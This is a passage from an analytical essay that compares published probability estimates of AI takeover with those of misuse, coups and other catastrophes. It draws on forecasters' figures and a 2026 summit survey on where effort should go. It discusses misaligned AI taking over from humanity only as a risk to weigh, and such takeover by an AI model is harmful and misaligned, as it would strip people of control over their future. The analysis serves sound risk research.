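Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher mentioned earlier, published a similar breakdown in 2023. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% has three parts:

| | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
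| Some other permanent mistake, such as a lasting dystopia | 15% |

Takeover accounts for 48% of the risk and everything else for 52%. Christiano added the three figures together, so he must have counted each future only once, which makes them realised probabilities. They also allow for people trying to prevent a takeover. Of the 22 points for takeover, 15 come from AI that humans build and 7 from later AI that those systems build. Christiano thought the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover.

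The 52% is an upper limit on the share from misuse and power concentration, because the last row also includes humanity "driving ourselves crazy" or making unwise commitments. The split also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Christiano put the chance that most people die within the ten years at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. Takeover's share is therefore 55% if a catastrophe means that most people die.

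Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same question on different days, and that only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. A difference between 48% and 52% is therefore not meaningful, but his figures do show that he thought neither side was negligible.

### An order hidden in the arithmetic

In estimates posted in reply to Christiano, one commenter assumed an order of events, perhaps unintentionally. The commenter set aside 33% for futures that fit no category. In the rest, the commenter gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and AI a 40% chance of taking over before anybody solved alignment. The commenter's overall estimates were 24% for takeover and 31% for doom.

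The commenter calculated the 24% as 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40, removing the futures that misuse would ruin and applying the risk of takeover to the rest. Misuse then accounts for 6.7 percentage points, or 22% of the total. Counting takeover first instead gives takeover 26.8 points and misuse 4.0, which lowers the share of misuse to 13%. The total is 31% in either order, so a reader can't tell from it which order was used.

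The blogger Scott Alexander gave two more recent estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs that humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%. However, Alexander usually gives his overall probability of doom as 20%.

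Alexander's 24 points include AI that is only partly misaligned, AI that faithfully serves an abhorrent regime, and a bioweapon or nuclear war before superintelligence arrives. Misalignment's share is therefore at least 45%, but his figures don't show how much more. The calculation also puts AI takeover first, although the bioweapon would come before it.

A critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives much lower numbers. The reviewer estimates a 10% chance that AI never becomes superintelligent. If it does, the reviewer gives a 70% chance that it is aligned by default, then a 70% chance that better methods align it if it isn't, a 60% chance that people shut it down after a near miss if those methods fail, and a 20% chance that it fails to overpower humanity if people don't shut it down. Multiplying the chances that each of these doesn't happen gives a 2.6% risk from misalignment.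 The calculation leaves out the chance that people don't survive misuse first, so this is close to a stand-alone figure. The reviewer separately estimates a risk of about 8% that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The next table lists the four sets of figures together. The last column shows the probability of the other catastrophes if the first kind does not occur.

| | Takeover or loss of control | Other catastrophes | Others' share | Others, if the first is avoided |
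| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest entry, 2023 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 51% | 6% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 52% | 31% |
| Book reviewer | 2.6% | 8% | 75% | 8% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | 20% | 24% | 55% | 30% |

In all four rows, other catastrophes account for at least half of the risk, compared with the 1% that a convinced pessimist would calculate. The main reason is that no estimate in the table puts misalignment above 22%, so preemption can remove at most about a fifth of the other risks. These estimates don't refute the pessimists' arithmetic, because they don't share its first premise, that misalignment is nearly certain. People who accept that premise have little reason to publish a careful breakdown of the other risks, so the table probably under-represents them.

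The invented 20% that the earlier examples used for misuse and power concentration falls within the last column's range of 6% to 31%. It may be somewhat high, because the higher estimates also include things other than those two.

### Takeover estimates from 2026

Greenblatt, who also made the estimate of deaths after a takeover, was asked in a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*) for the chance of an event by 2040 that people would recognise as an AI takeover. He answered "around 35 or 40%". In a 2026 forum comment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35%.

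Both figures are realised probabilities, but neither comes with a matching figure for misuse or power concentration. Shlegeris says takeover is the main reason he expects a huge number of deaths in the next decade. That ranks takeover above the other causes by deaths, but not necessarily by probability.

We can combine Greenblatt's 40% with the last column of the table, though this mixes different people's beliefs. If takeover always came first, the other risks would have a realised probability of 4% to 19% and a share of 8% to 32%. That is well above the pessimists' 1%, even though Greenblatt is far more worried about takeover than most people.

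A few forecasters have also given figures that imply yearly hazards for the other risks, which could replace the values invented for the earlier model of delays. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause in AI development, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. Together these come to about 0.5% a year. For power concentration, the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* give Tom Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years, or about 0.35% a year. The interview first appeared in July 2025 as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*.

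Adding the two gives just under 0.9% a year. In the earlier model, with five years before a takeover is possible and a 30% yearly hazard after that, the other risks' share would be about 7%, compared with 15% at the invented rate of 2%. The 7% could be too high, since a coup might succeed in only one country and some of Alexander's disasters have little to do with AI. It could also be too low, because Alexander was imagining a world in which AI had stopped improving.

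### What the 2026 Summit survey measured

The largest recent set of answers from people who work on these risks comes from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only event. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

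These figures don't measure the risk shares, because the question didn't separate misaligned AI from human dictators, or even AI from other dangers. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment much more likely, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

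The organisers did separate the risks when they asked where the field should put more or less effort. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), AI-enabled human takeover scored an average of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. These scores measure preferences about effort rather than estimates of likelihood, though a reader could easily conclude from them that specialists now consider a human seizure of power the likelier of the two.

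One critic argued that the choice of attendees and reading material had partly produced the poll's result. The organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, the critic said, and had given them a reading list that included widely read memos in which prominent members of the community promoted work on human takeover. The organisers had then polled the attendees and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

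An organiser accepted that the event drew on a particular community and that the memos might have influenced some people. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and many respondents had probably answered before reading them. The organiser also said that existing disagreements about resources had partly prompted the survey. Without a record of who had read what before answering, nobody can tell how much the memos affected the results. The selection of attendees is a more serious problem, and it also affects the 25% figure.

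### Why more effort doesn't mean more likely

Even a representative group could want more effort on a risk it considered less likely, because the question was about changes from the current level and misalignment already gets far more attention than the other risks. One respondent said that all the risks deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas those agencies might themselves seize power.

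Suppose a respondent puts misaligned takeover at 20% and a lasting human seizure of power at 5%, and believes that 640 people work on the first and 40 on the second. On the earlier assumption that each doubling of the workforce removes the same number of percentage points from either risk, one more person would reduce the risk of human takeover by about 16 times as much as they would reduce the risk of misaligned takeover, even though human takeover is only a quarter as likely. That respondent could sensibly answer "much more" for human takeover and "less" for misalignment.

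*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post introducing a report on the subject, makes the same distinction. It calls the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover "but much more neglected". Importance is also different from probability, since it depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. In a related discussion, one commenter considered the possibility that rule by a few humans would lose only a tenth of the future's value while an AI takeover would lose nearly all of it. Preventing coups would then matter much less than their probability suggests.

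The wording may also have led some attendees to assume a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, and others to assume a larger budget, in which every risk could get more. A score of −0.14 for misalignment could come from a mixture of these two interpretations.

Views on misalignment also depended on when respondents expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more effort on preventing misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Preemption would produce this pattern if people who expect AGI soon also think there will be little time for anything else to go wrong first. But the respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also tended to give slightly higher estimates of the total risk, and they may simply have thought that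 work on misalignment couldn't wait. The organisers didn't ask which catastrophe would come first.
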